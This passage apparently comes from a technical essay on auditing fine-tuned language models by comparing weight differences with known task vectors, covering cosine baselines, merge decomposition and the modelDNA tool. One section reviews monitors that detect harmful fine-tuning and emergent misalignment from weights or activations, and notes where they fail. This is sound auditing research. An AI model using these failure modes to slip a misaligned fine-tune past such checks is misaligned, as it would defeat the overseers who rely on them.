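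These experiments don't provide several of the numbers an auditor would want. McClendon trained each specialist once, and the RoBERTa-base experiment used a model far smaller than those people deploy now, so neither gives a cross-seed cosine for a large language model. The clustering experiments used full fine-tuning at one learning rate, and Park and Cho repeated one LoRA recipe. Ilharco and colleagues varied the learning rate, but only to see how it changed the accuracy of merged models. None of these experiments shows how similar the weight differences from two runs on the same task would be if one team used a much higher learning rate, or if one used reinforcement learning and the other imitated written examples. Unlike a single cosine, a classifier trained on many adapters might learn to ignore such differences in training.

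### The starting matrix in LoRA

LoRA adds its own confound because a run starts with random numbers in the matrix A. The matrix B starts at zero, so the product of the two is zero and the model initially behaves like the base. Training then changes both matrices.

McClendon computes the inner product of two LoRA changes from the adapters alone:

⟨B₁A₁, B₂A₂⟩ = ⟨B₁ᵀB₂, A₁A₂ᵀ⟩.

Here ⟨ , ⟩ is the inner product, and ᵀ swaps a matrix's rows and columns. For rank 16, the right-hand side needs only two 16-by-16 matrices. It also shows the confound: if the rows of A₁ are nearly perpendicular to the rows of A₂, then A₁A₂ᵀ is nearly zero, and so is the inner product, whatever values training gives B₁ and B₂.

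The first step of training shows the problem most clearly, because random starting matrices have nearly perpendicular rows. Let G be the gradient of the loss with respect to the full matrix W, and let η be the step size. One step of plain gradient descent leaves A unchanged, because B is still zero, and changes B by −ηGAᵀ. The weight difference is then −ηGAᵀA, which contains only the part of the gradient that lies along the rows of A.

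Suppose W has one row and two columns, the adapter has rank 1, and the training data give the gradient (3, 4). The weight difference is proportional to (3, 0) if A starts as (1, 0), and to (0, 4) if A starts as (0, 1). These two weight differences have a cosine of 0, even though the runs used identical data. Now suppose a different task gives the gradient (3, −4), which has a cosine of −0.28 with the first gradient. If both tasks start from A = (1, 0), both weight differences are proportional to (3, 0), and their cosine is 1.

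In a large matrix the effect is less arbitrary, because A has more rows and their random variations average out. Suppose W has d columns, the adapter has rank r, and the gradients of two runs have cosine ρ. If we treat the rows of A as random perpendicular directions of equal length, the typical cosines after one step are as follows.

| Runs compared after one step | Typical cosine | For ρ = 1, r = 16, d = 4,096 |
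|---|---|---|
| LoRA, same starting A | ρ | 1 |
| LoRA, independent starting A | ρ·r/d | 0.004 |
| LoRA and full fine-tuning | ρ·√(r/d) | 0.06 |

Later steps also change A, so two runs can move towards the same directions and their cosine can rise. But the table gives a reason to expect the weight differences of LoRA runs to be less similar than the training that produced them, and it suggests another reading of McClendon's results. The cosine between the two specialists grew from 0.002 at the first iteration to 0.103 at the ninth. If the specialists started from different random matrices, as McClendon's calibration assumes, their cosine would start near zero even if their tasks were identical. Some of the later growth may come from the adapters moving away from their random starts.

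The random adapters show that LoRA alone doesn't raise the cosine to 0.10, but not whether the random starts kept it low. The pair of checkpoints that scored about 0.8 doesn't settle this either, because both came from the same starting A matrix. Two runs on the same tasks with different starting matrices would give a fairer upper limit. Park and Cho made that kind of comparison, though in image models, and got 0.14 to 0.24. Compared with those figures, a cosine of 0.10 between two difficulty levels looks substantial.

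A shared start causes the opposite mistake by making unrelated tasks look similar. Two teams that run the same software with the same seed, rank and choice of matrices will normally begin from the same A. Whatever their gradients share then appears at nearly full strength, including what they would share on any task. An auditor who uses one seed for every library entry could therefore make the entries look too much alike, and a suspect trained with that seed could resemble all of them. The ordinary fine-tunes in the null distribution should include some that share the library's seed and some that don't. If the auditor knows the developer's seed, using it for the library should make a real same-task match easier to find, as long as the null distribution uses it too.

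### Components that most fine-tunes share

Two fine-tunes of a language model can also resemble each other because both teach something that most fine-tunes teach. A legal assistant and a medical assistant may both learn to follow instructions and to answer in the same chat format. Suppose their task vectors are g + s₁ and g + s₂, where g is common to both, and s₁ and s₂ are equally long and perpendicular to g and to each other. The cosine is then

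|g|² / (|g|² + |s|²),

where |s| is the length of s₁ or s₂. For example, (2, 0, 1) and (0, 2, 1) share only their last entry, and their cosine is 1/5. So a common component that holds a fifth of the squared length would make unrelated assistants score 0.2 against each other, as much as two runs on the same image task did.

Some evidence suggests that such components exist. Gueta and colleagues found that averaging the weights of their fine-tuned models gave a starting point for further fine-tuning that was at least as good as the original base on 11 of 12 datasets, with an average gain of 3.06 points. It also helped on tasks that the averaged models hadn't trained on. Averaging tends to cancel changes specific to each dataset and keep shared ones, so the fine-tunes probably had something useful in common. However, the experiments used short classification tasks, so they don't show how much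 of a modern chat model's task vector comes from its format.

Weight differences can have a very large part in common when the fine-tunes are all of one kind. In *Interpreting the Weight Space of Customized Diffusion Models*, Dravid, Gandelsman and colleagues (2024) collected more than 60,000 versions of one image generator, each fine-tuned to depict a different person. They modelled the weights of all these versions as lying in a single subspace, spanned by a limited number of directions, and could sample new customised models from it. In such a library, a strong resemblance between a suspect model and an entry might mean only that both depict some person. To identify the person, an auditor would have to compare the models' positions within the subspace.

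An auditor can try to remove the common part by averaging many task vectors and subtracting the average from every vector before computing cosines. Developers sometimes do something similar before merging, and McClendon cites a method by Xiong and colleagues that subtracts a shared vector to make the remainders closer to perpendicular. With a small library, the subtraction itself distorts the cosines. If n library vectors are perpendicular and equally long, subtracting their average gives every pair a cosine of −1/(n − 1), which is −0.25 for a library of five. Estimating the common part from a separate set of ordinary fine-tunes is safer. These should resemble the suspect in format and training method, or the subtraction will not remove the similarities those cause.

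### Length, timing and concentration

An auditor can also compare the length of a weight difference, both overall and in each layer, with the lengths for known fine-tunes. These lengths often reveal more about the training recipe than about the task. A difference that is exactly zero outside certain matrices, and has low rank inside them, suggests LoRA and shows which matrices the developer adapted. The overall length of McClendon's task vectors grew about fourfold during training on the same tasks. Gueta and colleagues found no clear groups when they used ordinary distance between models instead of cosine similarity. They suspected this was because weights grow during training for reasons that have little to do with the data.

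A task vector's direction can settle much earlier than its length. Ilharco and colleagues compared CLIP task vectors from partway through fine-tuning with the final ones and found that they quickly came to point the same way. When they added intermediate MNIST and EuroSAT vectors to the base model, accuracy stopped improving after a few hundred of the 2,000 steps. If language models behave similarly, an auditor could build library entries from short runs and recognise a run even if the developer deployed a different checkpoint from it. But checkpoints from the same run are similar partly because the later one includes the earlier one's updates. Even if every step went in a random direction, the task vector at the halfway point would have a cosine of about 0.71 with the final one, so a high cosine doesn't by itself show that training had found a stable direction for the task.

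The part of a task vector that matters for behaviour can be very small. *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models* describes a method for keeping a few weights from a fine-tuned model and resetting the rest to their base values. Keeping 0.01% of the weights (about 12,000 in a model with 120 million) was enough to recover 95% of the fine-tuned accuracy in a RoBERTa model, and GPT-2 needed 0.05%. Task vectors from two runs could be similar on those weights and still have a low cosine similarity overall, because the cosine includes all the other weights. An auditor could compare only the selected weights, but this would help only if separate runs put the skill in the same weights, and the small number of weights doesn't show that they do.

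A change can also be concentrated in a few of a matrix's *singular vectors*, the input and output directions along which the matrix acts, ordered by strength. LoRA guarantees this, since a rank-16 change has at most 16 of each. A cosine over all the weights can miss the overlap between two such changes. McClendon cites work by Marczak and colleagues in which task vectors with a small overall cosine nonetheless shared many of their strongest directions. In two dimensions, one fine-tuning might double the effect of a change along the first axis relative to the second, and another might do the reverse with one sign flipped:

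ΔW₁ = diag(2, 1), ΔW₂ = diag(1, −2),

where diag lists the entries on a matrix's diagonal and all other entries are zero. Their inner product is 2 − 2 = 0, so the cosine is 0. But both changes act along the same two input directions and the same two output directions. An auditor who compared the directions would find that the two fine-tunings had modified the same parts of the matrix, though in different ways. McClendon did not measure this kind of overlap between the two AppWorld specialists, so their low cosine could hide some of it.

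## Testing one known task vector against a weight difference

The simplest audit compares the suspect model with a single library entry. Let D be the unknown weight difference and t the known task vector, and write

D = a·t + r,

where a is a number and r is whatever t doesn't account for. If the developer merged the library checkpoint into the model, a is its merge coefficient and r contains the other ingredients. If the developer trained separately on a similar task, a isn't a coefficient that anybody chose, but it still measures how far the model moved in the direction of t.

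D and t don't fix a, because r can absorb any change in it. The usual choice is the value that makes r as short as possible. The squared length of r is

|D − a·t|² = |D|² − 2a⟨D, t⟩ + a²|t|²,

and its slope with respect to a is zero when a equals the *projection coefficient*

â = ⟨D, t⟩ / |t|².

The cosine similarity uses the same inner product but divides by both lengths:

c = ⟨D, t⟩ / (|D|·|t|) = â·|t| / |D|.

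In the three-weight example, the merge with 0.6 of the law vector and 0.8 of the medicine vector has a cosine of 0.6 with the law vector and a projection coefficient of 0.6. If the developer doubles the medicine coefficient to 1.6, the projection coefficient stays at 0.6 but the cosine falls to 0.35, because D is now longer. If the medicine coefficient stays at 0.8 but the library's law vector comes from a run that stopped early, so that it has the right direction but half the length, the cosine stays at 0.6 and the projection coefficient doubles to 1.2.

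The projection coefficient suits a same-run match, where the length of t is known to be right and the developer may have added a lot of other training. For a same-task match, the cosine is more suitable because the length of t mostly reflects the training recipe. Both measures are inaccurate if r overlaps with t. The error in the projection coefficient is then ⟨r, t⟩/|t|², and fitting several library vectors at once removes the part caused by the other vectors in the fit.

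A single number can't always distinguish a merge from independent training on the same task. If D and t are equally long and their cosine is 0.2, the developer may have merged in the library checkpoint at a coefficient of 0.2, or may have trained on the same task without using that checkpoint. Computing the coefficient separately for each weight matrix can help. A plain merge uses one coefficient everywhere, so the values should cluster around 0.2 as long as the other components of D are nearly perpendicular to t. Independent runs give less even values. In *The Weight of Silence* (2026), a study of chess reasoning in a language model, two independently trained reinforcement-learning updates had an overall cosine of 0.034, but the cosines for the 280 individual matrices ranged from −0.205 to 0.240. Uneven coefficients don't rule out a merge, though, because merging software lets developers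 set different coefficients for different layers.

### Why random vectors are the wrong comparison

Two random directions in a space of 7 billion weights typically have a cosine of about 0.00001. Judged against this baseline, a cosine of 0.001 would be more than 80 standard deviations from chance, and an auditor would find a match almost everywhere.

Even when two training methods are very different, the cosine between their weight differences can exceed the random level. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) compares the weight differences produced by GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method, and by evolution strategies, which try random changes to the weights and move towards the ones that help. In models with 3 to 4 billion weights, the two methods' weight differences were practically perpendicular, but their cosines of around 0.0001 were still about six times the random level.

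The gap is much wider for the strongest directions of change. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (2026) takes the top 16 output directions of each matrix's weight change and measures their overlap between two runs, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). In the small language model SmolLM2-360M, random directions scored 0.02, runs on different data 0.12 to 0.13, and runs on the same data with different seeds 0.34 to 0.51. An auditor who used random directions as the baseline would mistake every pair of unrelated runs for a match, but the same-data pairs still stand out clearly against a baseline of unrelated runs. However, this measure ignores the sign of a change. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, two seeds of a run trained on preferred and rejected answers overlapped at 0.28, and swapping the preferences still gave an overlap of 0.27.

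Part of the background similarity comes from directions that many fine-tunes share. *The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis* (2025) reports that about 500 LoRA adapters for Mistral-7B lie mostly in one shared low-dimensional subspace. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) finds modest positive cosines between reinforcement-learning updates from different domains, with three reasoning domains closer to each other than to instruction following or agent tasks. Those cosines come from vectors compressed to 256 numbers by a random projection. The projection alone adds an error of about 0.06 to each cosine, so an auditor looking for small cosines should use all the weights.

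### Removing the common component

Once the null distribution comes from benign fine-tunes of the same base, the auditor can sharpen the test by removing the component those fine-tunes share. This is easiest when the auditor already has that component. In *ACLArena* (2026), a version of Qwen3-8B went through reinforcement learning in four domains, one after another. When weight differences were measured from the original base, the search-domain checkpoint's difference had a cosine of about 0.57 with those of each of the two later checkpoints, because both included all of its training. When each domain's vector covered only its own stage of training, no cosine between domains exceeded 0.004 in absolute value.

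Usually the auditor has to estimate the common component, for example as the average g of n ordinary fine-tunes. The suspect may contain it at a different strength, so it is safer to project it out than to subtract it:

t′ = t − (⟨t, g⟩ / |g|²)·g,

and likewise for D. Take the earlier case in which a common component holds a fifth of every vector's squared length, so that unrelated assistants score 0.20 against each other. Projecting out an average of five references lowers that to 0.10, and an average of fifty lowers it to 0.02. Five are too few because 44% of their average's squared length still comes from the peculiarities of those five models.

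The auditor needs a separate set of ordinary fine-tunes for the null distribution, because projecting out the references' average also removes some of what is peculiar to each reference. In this example, the five references would score exactly 0 against the cleaned library vector, so an ordinary new fine-tune that scored 0.10 would look like a match.

In *Training Leaves Traces*, Thakur and Khoury (2026) use the same idea to test whether two models share an ancestor. They compare products of neighbouring weight matrices, which acquire a similar component in any trained model of this type. Removing that component reduced the similarity between small GPT-2 models with no common ancestor from 0.027 to 0.0015.

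### From a score to a p-value

A p-value is the probability that a model without the library entry would score at least as high as the suspect did. With n independent references, the auditor can compute one by ranking the suspect's score among theirs. If the suspect lacks the entry and nothing else distinguishes it from the references, its score is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places. Its chance of ranking first is therefore 1/(n + 1), which is the smallest p-value this method can give. With Khilar's five ordinary fine-tunes, that minimum would be 0.17. An auditor needs at least 19 references to reach 0.05 and 99 to reach 0.01.

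Suppose 20 references score 0.05 on average against a medical vector, with a standard deviation of 0.02. The suspect scores 0.20, which is higher than any of the references and 7.5 standard deviations above their average. The implications of this result depend heavily on what the auditor assumes about the background.

| Assumption about innocent models | Probability of scoring 0.20 or more |
|---|---|
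| Their differences are random vectors | Effectively zero |
| Scores are normal, mean 0.05, standard deviation 0.02 | About 3 in 100 trillion |
| Scores have that mean and standard deviation, in any distribution | At most 1.7% |
| The suspect is exchangeable with the 20 references | 4.8% |

The first assumption is useless because it would flag the average reference too. The second gives much more confidence than twenty scores can support. They show very little about the far tail of the distribution, which may well be long because some tasks are much closer to medicine than others. I would report the 4.8% with the full list of reference scores, and include fine-tunes on biology and pharmacy among the references.

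The ranking argument requires references that are independent and comparable with the suspect. Thakur and Khoury point out that descendants of one root model don't count as separate samples. By the same logic, ten checkpoints from one fine-tuning run count as roughly one reference. Good references are scarce, and ranking ignores the size of the gap between scores. In Thakur and Khoury's LLaMA-2 test, three known descendants scored between 0.336 and 0.996 against the original, while seven independently trained models of the same design scored at most 0.0004. The lowest descendant score is more than 800 times the highest unrelated score, but ranking against seven references can't give a p-value below 1/8.

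Searching a whole library requires even more references. With 20 references and 200 entries, a model fine-tuned on none of the library's tasks would rank first on nine or ten entries by chance. Testing each entry separately would take 3,999 references to reduce the expected number of false matches to 0.05. Standardising the scores for each entry, then ranking the models once by their highest standardised score across the library, needs fewer references.

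To find out what a true match would score, an auditor also needs to fine-tune a few models on the same task with different recipes. If these score between 0.14 and 0.24, as separate runs did in Park and Cho's image models, 0.20 is what to expect from a same-task match, but if they score 0.6, 0.20 needs some other explanation. Without such models, a low score means little. In *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, GRPO and evolution strategies reached similar accuracy, but the cosine between their updates was 0.0001, so neither update would have worked as a library entry for finding the other.

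### The Pangu–Qwen dispute

A public dispute in July 2025 was about how to interpret one such score. An anonymous group called HonestAGI accused Huawei of building its Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Pangu Pro MoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each word. The group claimed that Huawei had made it by "upcycling", which means converting an ordinary model into a mixture-of-experts model and training it further.

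Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, computed the standard deviation of the entries in each of the four attention matrices in every layer, which gives each model four curves running from the first layer to the last. They rescaled the curves to remove differences in overall size, then correlated each curve with the matching curve from another model. For Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B, the four correlations were 0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973, an average of 0.927.

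Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the charge the next day, saying the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models" (Reuters, *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's*, 2025). Reuters could not reach HonestAGI or find out who was behind it, and Alibaba did not immediately comment. The analysis later disappeared from GitHub (The Decoder, *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims*), though an archived copy survived.

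The correlation of 0.927 is unusually high even among trained models, but the margin is far smaller than it would be against random curves. Random curves with several dozen points would rarely correlate above 0.4. Most pairs in the group's comparison of twelve models fell between 0.3 and 0.7, presumably because trained models of this kind develop similar patterns from layer to layer, and pairs within the Qwen family reached 0.9. Only ten other models were available for comparison with Qwen2.5-14B, so a ranking test could not have given a p-value below 1/11, even if all ten had been unrelated to it.

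Bin Adil and Aamir write that people argued for days about the figure alone until somebody showed it next to the figures for unrelated pairs, and that no neutral party could rerun the analysis. They built their tool on the view that a false accusation is worse than a missed detection. It prints the background distribution with every score and declines to name a parent when its estimated probability of descent is between 0.5 and 0.9. It made no false accusations on 107 pairs of unrelated models. If the pairs were independent, that result would be compatible with a true error rate of up to about 3%. The real uncertainty is larger because the same models recur in many pairs.

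The dispute was about Pangu's lineage. Yoon and colleagues compared whole weights without subtracting a base model's weights, so even if they were right about the lineage, their figures contain no information about what Huawei trained Pangu on.

### Tests against a known behaviour

An auditor may want to compare a weight difference with a direction that represents bad behaviour in general. Fierro and Roger proposed this in 2025, using contrastive weight steering. The method fine-tunes a model once towards a behaviour and once towards its opposite, then subtracts one task vector from the other. The subtraction cancels what the two runs share, such as the answer format, so it removes much of the common component without a separate set of references.

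*Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (2026) reports the most favourable results for a comparison of this kind. It scores a checkpoint's weight change against two banks of reference checkpoints, one trained to comply with harmful requests and one trained on benign data. The main measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful checkpoint scores above a randomly chosen benign one, where 0.5 is chance. The average AUROC was 0.995 with only 5% of the training directed at the harmful objective. It was 0.998 against checkpoints trained with the same prompts, example order and seed, but to refuse. This control shows that the score responds to what the model learned to do with dangerous requests, not just to their topic. Other settings used harmful data from a different collection than the references, or entirely new prompts.

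An AUROC of 0.995 is not enough for screening a large public hub. If both groups' scores were normal with equal spread, a threshold that flagged 1% of benign models would catch about 90% of harmful ones. If one model in a hundred were harmful, about half of the flagged models would be benign. The experiment also used LoRA checkpoints that changed only two kinds of attention matrix, so the figures may not carry over to full fine-tuning or merges.

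A single behaviour direction did much worse in a test from *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026). Emergent misalignment is the tendency of a model trained on something narrowly bad, such as insecure code, to behave badly on unrelated questions. Nadaf measured how strongly Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct preferred misaligned answers to aligned ones on such questions, and computed the gradient of that preference, which is the direction in weight space that increases it fastest. Nadaf then computed the cosine between this gradient and various weight changes.

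| Weight change | Cosine with the misalignment gradient |
|---|---|
| Random direction | 0.0000029 |
| First training step on insecure code | 0.0192 |
| First training step on benign chat | 0.0233 |
| First step on insecure code, with the link between prompts and code destroyed | 0.0316 |
| Three finished fine-tunes known to be misaligned | about 0.003 to 0.004 |

Every real weight change in the table, including the one from benign chat, looks like a strong match for misalignment when compared with random directions. But the misaligned models all score lower than benign chat, so none stands out against that baseline. A real signal appeared only in a tightly matched comparison. When Nadaf compared insecure code with the same code framed as teaching material, the insecure version pushed harder towards misalignment on 69% of 75 groups of prompts. The difference was about 7% of the component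 that both versions shared. Auditors rarely have such a closely matched dataset to compare with a suspect model's training data.

Nadaf's result applies to one model, and the direction was a gradient at the starting weights rather than a task vector from a finished run. This and the reference banks' more direct kind of harmful training may partly explain why the banks did so much better. In another of Nadaf's experiments, removing a small set of directions from the model's activations throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, but removing them from the weight gradient had no effect (26.6% against 26.7%). Training could evidently reach the same behaviour through other weight changes, so a low score against one weight direction doesn't show that the behaviour is absent.

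An auditor who is allowed to run the model can compare activations instead. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) tracked how LoRA fine-tuning moved four language models along seven activation directions related to alignment. On 468 checkpoints from three held-out datasets, its monitors missed 1.8% of the dangerous cases and wrongly flagged 2.0% of the others. On a fourth dataset, benign fine-tuning also moved the models a long way, so distance alone would have been misleading, but the pattern across all seven directions still separated the dangerous runs from the benign ones.

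## Decomposing a weight difference into a library of known task vectors

Projection coefficients are inaccurate when the ingredients of a merge overlap, as those of related fine-tunes often do. An auditor can correct them by fitting the whole library at once:

D = a₁t₁ + a₂t₂ + … + aₙtₙ + r.

Here t₁ to tₙ are the library's task vectors and r is the fit residual. Least squares chooses the coefficients that make r as short as possible. At that point r is perpendicular to every library vector, because otherwise a small change in some coefficient would shorten it further. Taking the inner product of both sides with each tᵢ therefore eliminates r and leaves n equations for the n coefficients:

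⟨t₁, tᵢ⟩a₁ + ⟨t₂, tᵢ⟩a₂ + … + ⟨tₙ, tᵢ⟩aₙ = ⟨D, tᵢ⟩.

The inner products on the left form an n × n matrix G, the *inner-product matrix* (many papers call it the Gram matrix). If b is the list of inner products on the right, the solution is a = G⁻¹b. When the library vectors are all perpendicular, every off-diagonal entry of G is zero and each coefficient equals the projection coefficient. When they overlap, the off-diagonal entries measure the overlap, and multiplying b by G⁻¹ corrects for it.

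For example, let the law and medicine vectors have length 1 and a cosine of 0.5, and let a developer merge them at 0.6 and 0.8. The projection coefficients are 1.0 and 1.1. Both are too high, because each also counts part of the other ingredient. The equations are

a₁ + 0.5a₂ = 1.0 and 0.5a₁ + a₂ = 1.1,

and their solution is 0.6 and 0.8.

G also keeps the computation small. For 200 library entries it has 200 rows and columns, however many weights the models have. The auditor computes it once and then needs only 200 new inner products for each suspect. The squared length of the residual equals |D|² − (a₁b₁ + … + aₙbₙ), so once the auditor has the length of D, computing it takes no further pass over the weights. *Task Vector Bases* (Zeng, He and colleagues, 2025) uses the same property to compress collections of task vectors. Once G has been computed, its optimisation no longer handles anything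 the size of a model.

### Raw weights and the sum-to-one constraint

A merge is also a combination of the models' raw weights. Replacing each task vector in the merge formula by θᵢ − θ₀ gives, as in *Learning to Recover Task Experts from a Multi-Task Merged Model* (2026),

θ(merged) = (1 − λ₁ − λ₂ − …)θ₀ + λ₁θ₁ + λ₂θ₂ + …

The coefficients, including the one on the base, now add up to 1. In the three-weight model, with law at 0.6 and medicine at 0.8, the base's coefficient is −0.4. It is negative because the merge coefficients add up to more than 1, not because anybody subtracted the base model.

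Bin Adil and Aamir write that regressing the suspect's raw weights on the candidates' raw weights returns noise in practice, because fine-tunes of one base have raw cosines of 0.99 and above. The three-weight model has the same problem. Its base, law and medicine models have raw cosines between 0.992 and 0.996, although the two task vectors are perpendicular. Swapping the coefficients, so that law gets 0.8 and medicine 0.6, gives a merge with a raw cosine of 0.9997 to the original. The weight differences of the two merges have a cosine of 0.96, which makes the swap much easier to see.

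The remedy in modelDNA, their tool, is to require the coefficients to add up to 1. Call the suspect's weights y and the candidates' weights x₀, x₁, and so on. Writing the coefficient of x₀ as 1 minus the others turns the problem into

y − x₀ ≈ β₁(x₁ − x₀) + β₂(x₂ − x₀) + …

The candidate x₀ is the *pivot*. If it is the base model, the left side is the weight difference and the right side contains the task vectors, so this is the regression on the library again.

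The choice of pivot doesn't change the answer, because the set of combinations whose coefficients add up to 1 is the same for every pivot. Mistaking a fine-tune for the base is therefore harmless here, as long as the true base is also on the list. If the base is missing, the fit can represent only merges whose coefficients on the fine-tunes add up to 1. For the merge of 0.6 law and 0.8 medicine, it would return coefficients of 0.4 and 0.6 and leave a residual 28% as long as the weight difference.

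The constraint may matter less than Bin Adil and Aamir suggest. An unconstrained fit that includes the base is equivalent to fitting the same task vectors plus some multiple of the base weights. If the task vectors are nearly perpendicular to the base weights, leaving that multiple free hardly changes the other coefficients, at least in exact arithmetic. Fitting raw weights causes trouble when precision is limited, when an iterative solver stops early, or when the fit penalises large coefficients. The part that identifies the recipe may be only 2% as long as the weights, so small numerical errors can swamp it unless the base weights are subtracted first.

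### Library vectors that resemble each other

Subtraction doesn't help if two task vectors are nearly parallel, because raising one coefficient while lowering the other can leave the residual almost unchanged. If the cosine between the vectors is ρ, random error in the weight difference gives each coefficient 1/(1 − ρ²) times the variance it would have if the vectors were perpendicular.

Non-random errors can distort the fitted coefficients more than random ones. Suppose the suspect also contains an ingredient that isn't in the library, and that its vector has the same length as the library vectors and cosines of 0.10 and 0.05 with two of them. The last column of the table shows how much this ingredient shifts the fitted coefficients of those two vectors.

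| Cosine between two library vectors | Variance multiplied by | Standard error multiplied by | Shift from the unlisted ingredient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | +0.10, +0.05 |
| 0.2 | 1.04 | 1.02 | +0.09, +0.03 |
| 0.8 | 2.8 | 1.7 | +0.17, −0.08 |
| 0.95 | 10 | 3.2 | +0.54, −0.46 |
| 0.987 | 39 | 6.2 | +1.96, −1.89 |

Random error is often tolerable even in the last row. If the residual has the same length as a library vector and behaves like independent noise over 500,000 weights, the standard error of a coefficient is about 0.0014 for perpendicular vectors and 0.009 at a cosine of 0.987. But the unlisted ingredient would make it look as if the developer had added one checkpoint at nearly double strength and subtracted a very similar one. The sum of the two coefficients is much more stable, moving by only about 0.08 in both of the last two rows, so an auditor should report the sum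 without splitting it between the two checkpoints.

Vectors this similar come from fine-tuning an already fine-tuned model, or from training sibling models on overlapping data. Two of the three parents of the public merge Monarch-7B have task vectors with a cosine similarity of 0.987. For any pair above 0.95, modelDNA prints a warning that the fit can't reliably separate their contributions.

Most pairs of independent fine-tunes are far below that level. Li and colleagues found a mean cosine of 0.023 from the true base, which raises the variance by about 0.05%. From a wrong base they found a mean of 0.553, which would multiply the variance by only 1.4 for a pair, and by 2.2 for a hundred vectors that all had this cosine to one another. A wrong base therefore distorts what the coefficients mean much more than it reduces their precision.

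Checking entries in pairs can miss a dependence among three or more of them. Suppose the library contains the law vector, the medicine vector and a public merge that averages them. If the law and medicine vectors are perpendicular and equally long, the merge has a cosine of only 0.71 with each. But it is an exact linear combination of the two, so G has no inverse and infinitely many sets of coefficients fit equally well. Libraries taken from a public hub will contain such merges. The auditor can find them by regressing each entry on all the others and looking for residuals close to zero.

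### Non-negative and sparse fits

Even if a suspect model's weight difference combines only three task vectors from a library of 200, ordinary least squares will give almost every vector in the library a small nonzero coefficient, and it may give pairs of similar vectors large coefficients with opposite signs.

Requiring all coefficients to be zero or positive removes those opposing pairs. In the last row of the table, a non-negative fit would give the two near-twins shifts of 0.10 and 0, instead of +1.96 and −1.89. The constraint is reasonable if the developer only added models, but it hides real subtractions, such as the removal of toxicity or the analogy between Yelp and Amazon reviews. An auditor can fit with and without the constraint, then check whether a negative coefficient belongs to an isolated vector, which suggests subtraction, or to one of a similar pair, which suggests collinearity.

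A sparse fit limits the number of entries it uses. One common version minimises

½|D − (a₁t₁ + … + aₙtₙ)|² + μ(|a₁| + … + |aₙ|),

where a larger μ forces more coefficients to zero. For perpendicular vectors of length 1, it moves each projection coefficient towards zero by μ and sets those smaller than μ to exactly zero. With μ = 0.05, coefficients of 0.60, 0.20 and 0.03 become 0.55, 0.15 and 0. The fit has dropped the noise but understated both real ingredients. The penalty also depends on the lengths of the library vectors, because a short vector needs a larger coefficient to explain the same change, so the auditor should rescale the vectors to equal length first.

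Zhang and colleagues avoid this shrinkage in their merging method, which rewrites task vectors as combinations of a few learned features. They keep the K largest feature values at full strength and set the rest to zero. They learn the features by training an autoencoder on the task vectors, and the features don't correspond to named fine-tunes. They judge the method by how well the merged models perform. An auditor can get a similar result more simply by using the sparse fit to select entries and then estimating the coefficients with an ordinary least-squares fit on those entries alone.

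Selection makes chance matches look stronger, because the largest of 200 accidental coefficients will stand out. The null distribution should therefore come from running the whole procedure, including selection, on ordinary fine-tunes that contain none of the library entries.

### How modelDNA reads a merge

Bin Adil and Aamir apply the sum-to-one regression without downloading whole models. Their tool, modelDNA, first gives each weight matrix a standard name for its role, such as the query matrix in attention, so that it can match matrices across models with different naming schemes. It then uses the role, the layer number and a fixed seed to compute the positions of 32 blocks of 16,384 neighbouring entries. These positions do not depend on the weights, so modelDNA reads the same places in any two models of the same shape.

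A linear merge applies the same formula to every entry of a matrix, so the merged model's sampled entries are the same combination of the parents' sampled entries. This lets the tool fit the mixture to about 500,000 numbers instead of seven billion. It first fits all the samples together, then fits each role and layer separately. As a cross-check, it fits the same mixture to the model's normalisation and bias vectors, which it reads separately. It rejects merges that change the number of layers, because their matrices no longer correspond to the parents'.

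The most informative test used NeuralPipe-7B-slerp, a merge of two Mistral-7B fine-tunes with a published recipe. Slerp, or spherical linear interpolation, moves from one parent to the other along an arc instead of a straight line. If the parents' weight vectors have equal length and a cosine similarity of 0.99, a halfway slerp multiplies each by 0.501 instead of 0.500, so a linear fit is almost exact. From the first layer to the last, the recipe's interpolation setting passed through 0, 0.5, 0.3, 0.7 and 1 for the attention matrices, and 1, 0.5, 0.7, 0.3 and 0 for the feed-forward matrices.

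The single fit gave the parents weights of 0.644 and 0.356. Neither number appears in the recipe, whose curves both average 0.5 over the layers. With two parents, the overall weight is an average of the separate layer weights in which each matrix counts in proportion to the squared distance between the parents' versions of it, so the matrices where the parents differ most count most.

The layer-by-layer fits were much closer to the author's recipe. They recovered the attention curve with a correlation of 0.999 and a maximum error of 0.048, and the feed-forward curve with a correlation of 0.970. The only visible error in the feed-forward curve was at the first layer, where the parents are nearly identical and almost any weight fits equally well. The cross-check matched neither curve, which is correct because the recipe merged the normalisation vectors at a constant 0.5.

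### The gain over a single parent

NeuralPipe's fitted mixture had a raw cosine of 0.99996 with the merged model, but this isn't evidence of merging, because almost any mixture of Mistral fine-tunes would score nearly as high. Bin Adil and Aamir instead ask how much better a mixture fits than the best single candidate:

gain = 1 − (residual of the mixture) / (residual of the best single candidate).

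The gain for NeuralPipe was 0.78. An exact merge with constant coefficients scores close to 1, and a merge fine-tuned afterwards scores around 0.4. A sibling fine-tune of one of the candidates, which isn't a merge, scores around 0.25. The tool therefore reports a merge only if the gain is at least 0.30. Below that, it still prints the weights but labels the result as ambiguous or as a single parent.

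They attribute the 0.25 to chance, since adding an irrelevant second parent always removes some of the residual. Geometry gives the same number if the tool measures residuals by squared length. Suppose the suspect and two candidates are separate fine-tunes of one base, with perpendicular task vectors of length 1. The squared distance from the suspect to either candidate is 2. The midpoint of the two candidates is nearer to the base, so its squared distance from the suspect is only 1.5. The fit therefore gives each candidate a weight of 0.5 and removes a quarter of the residual, even though the suspect descends from neither.

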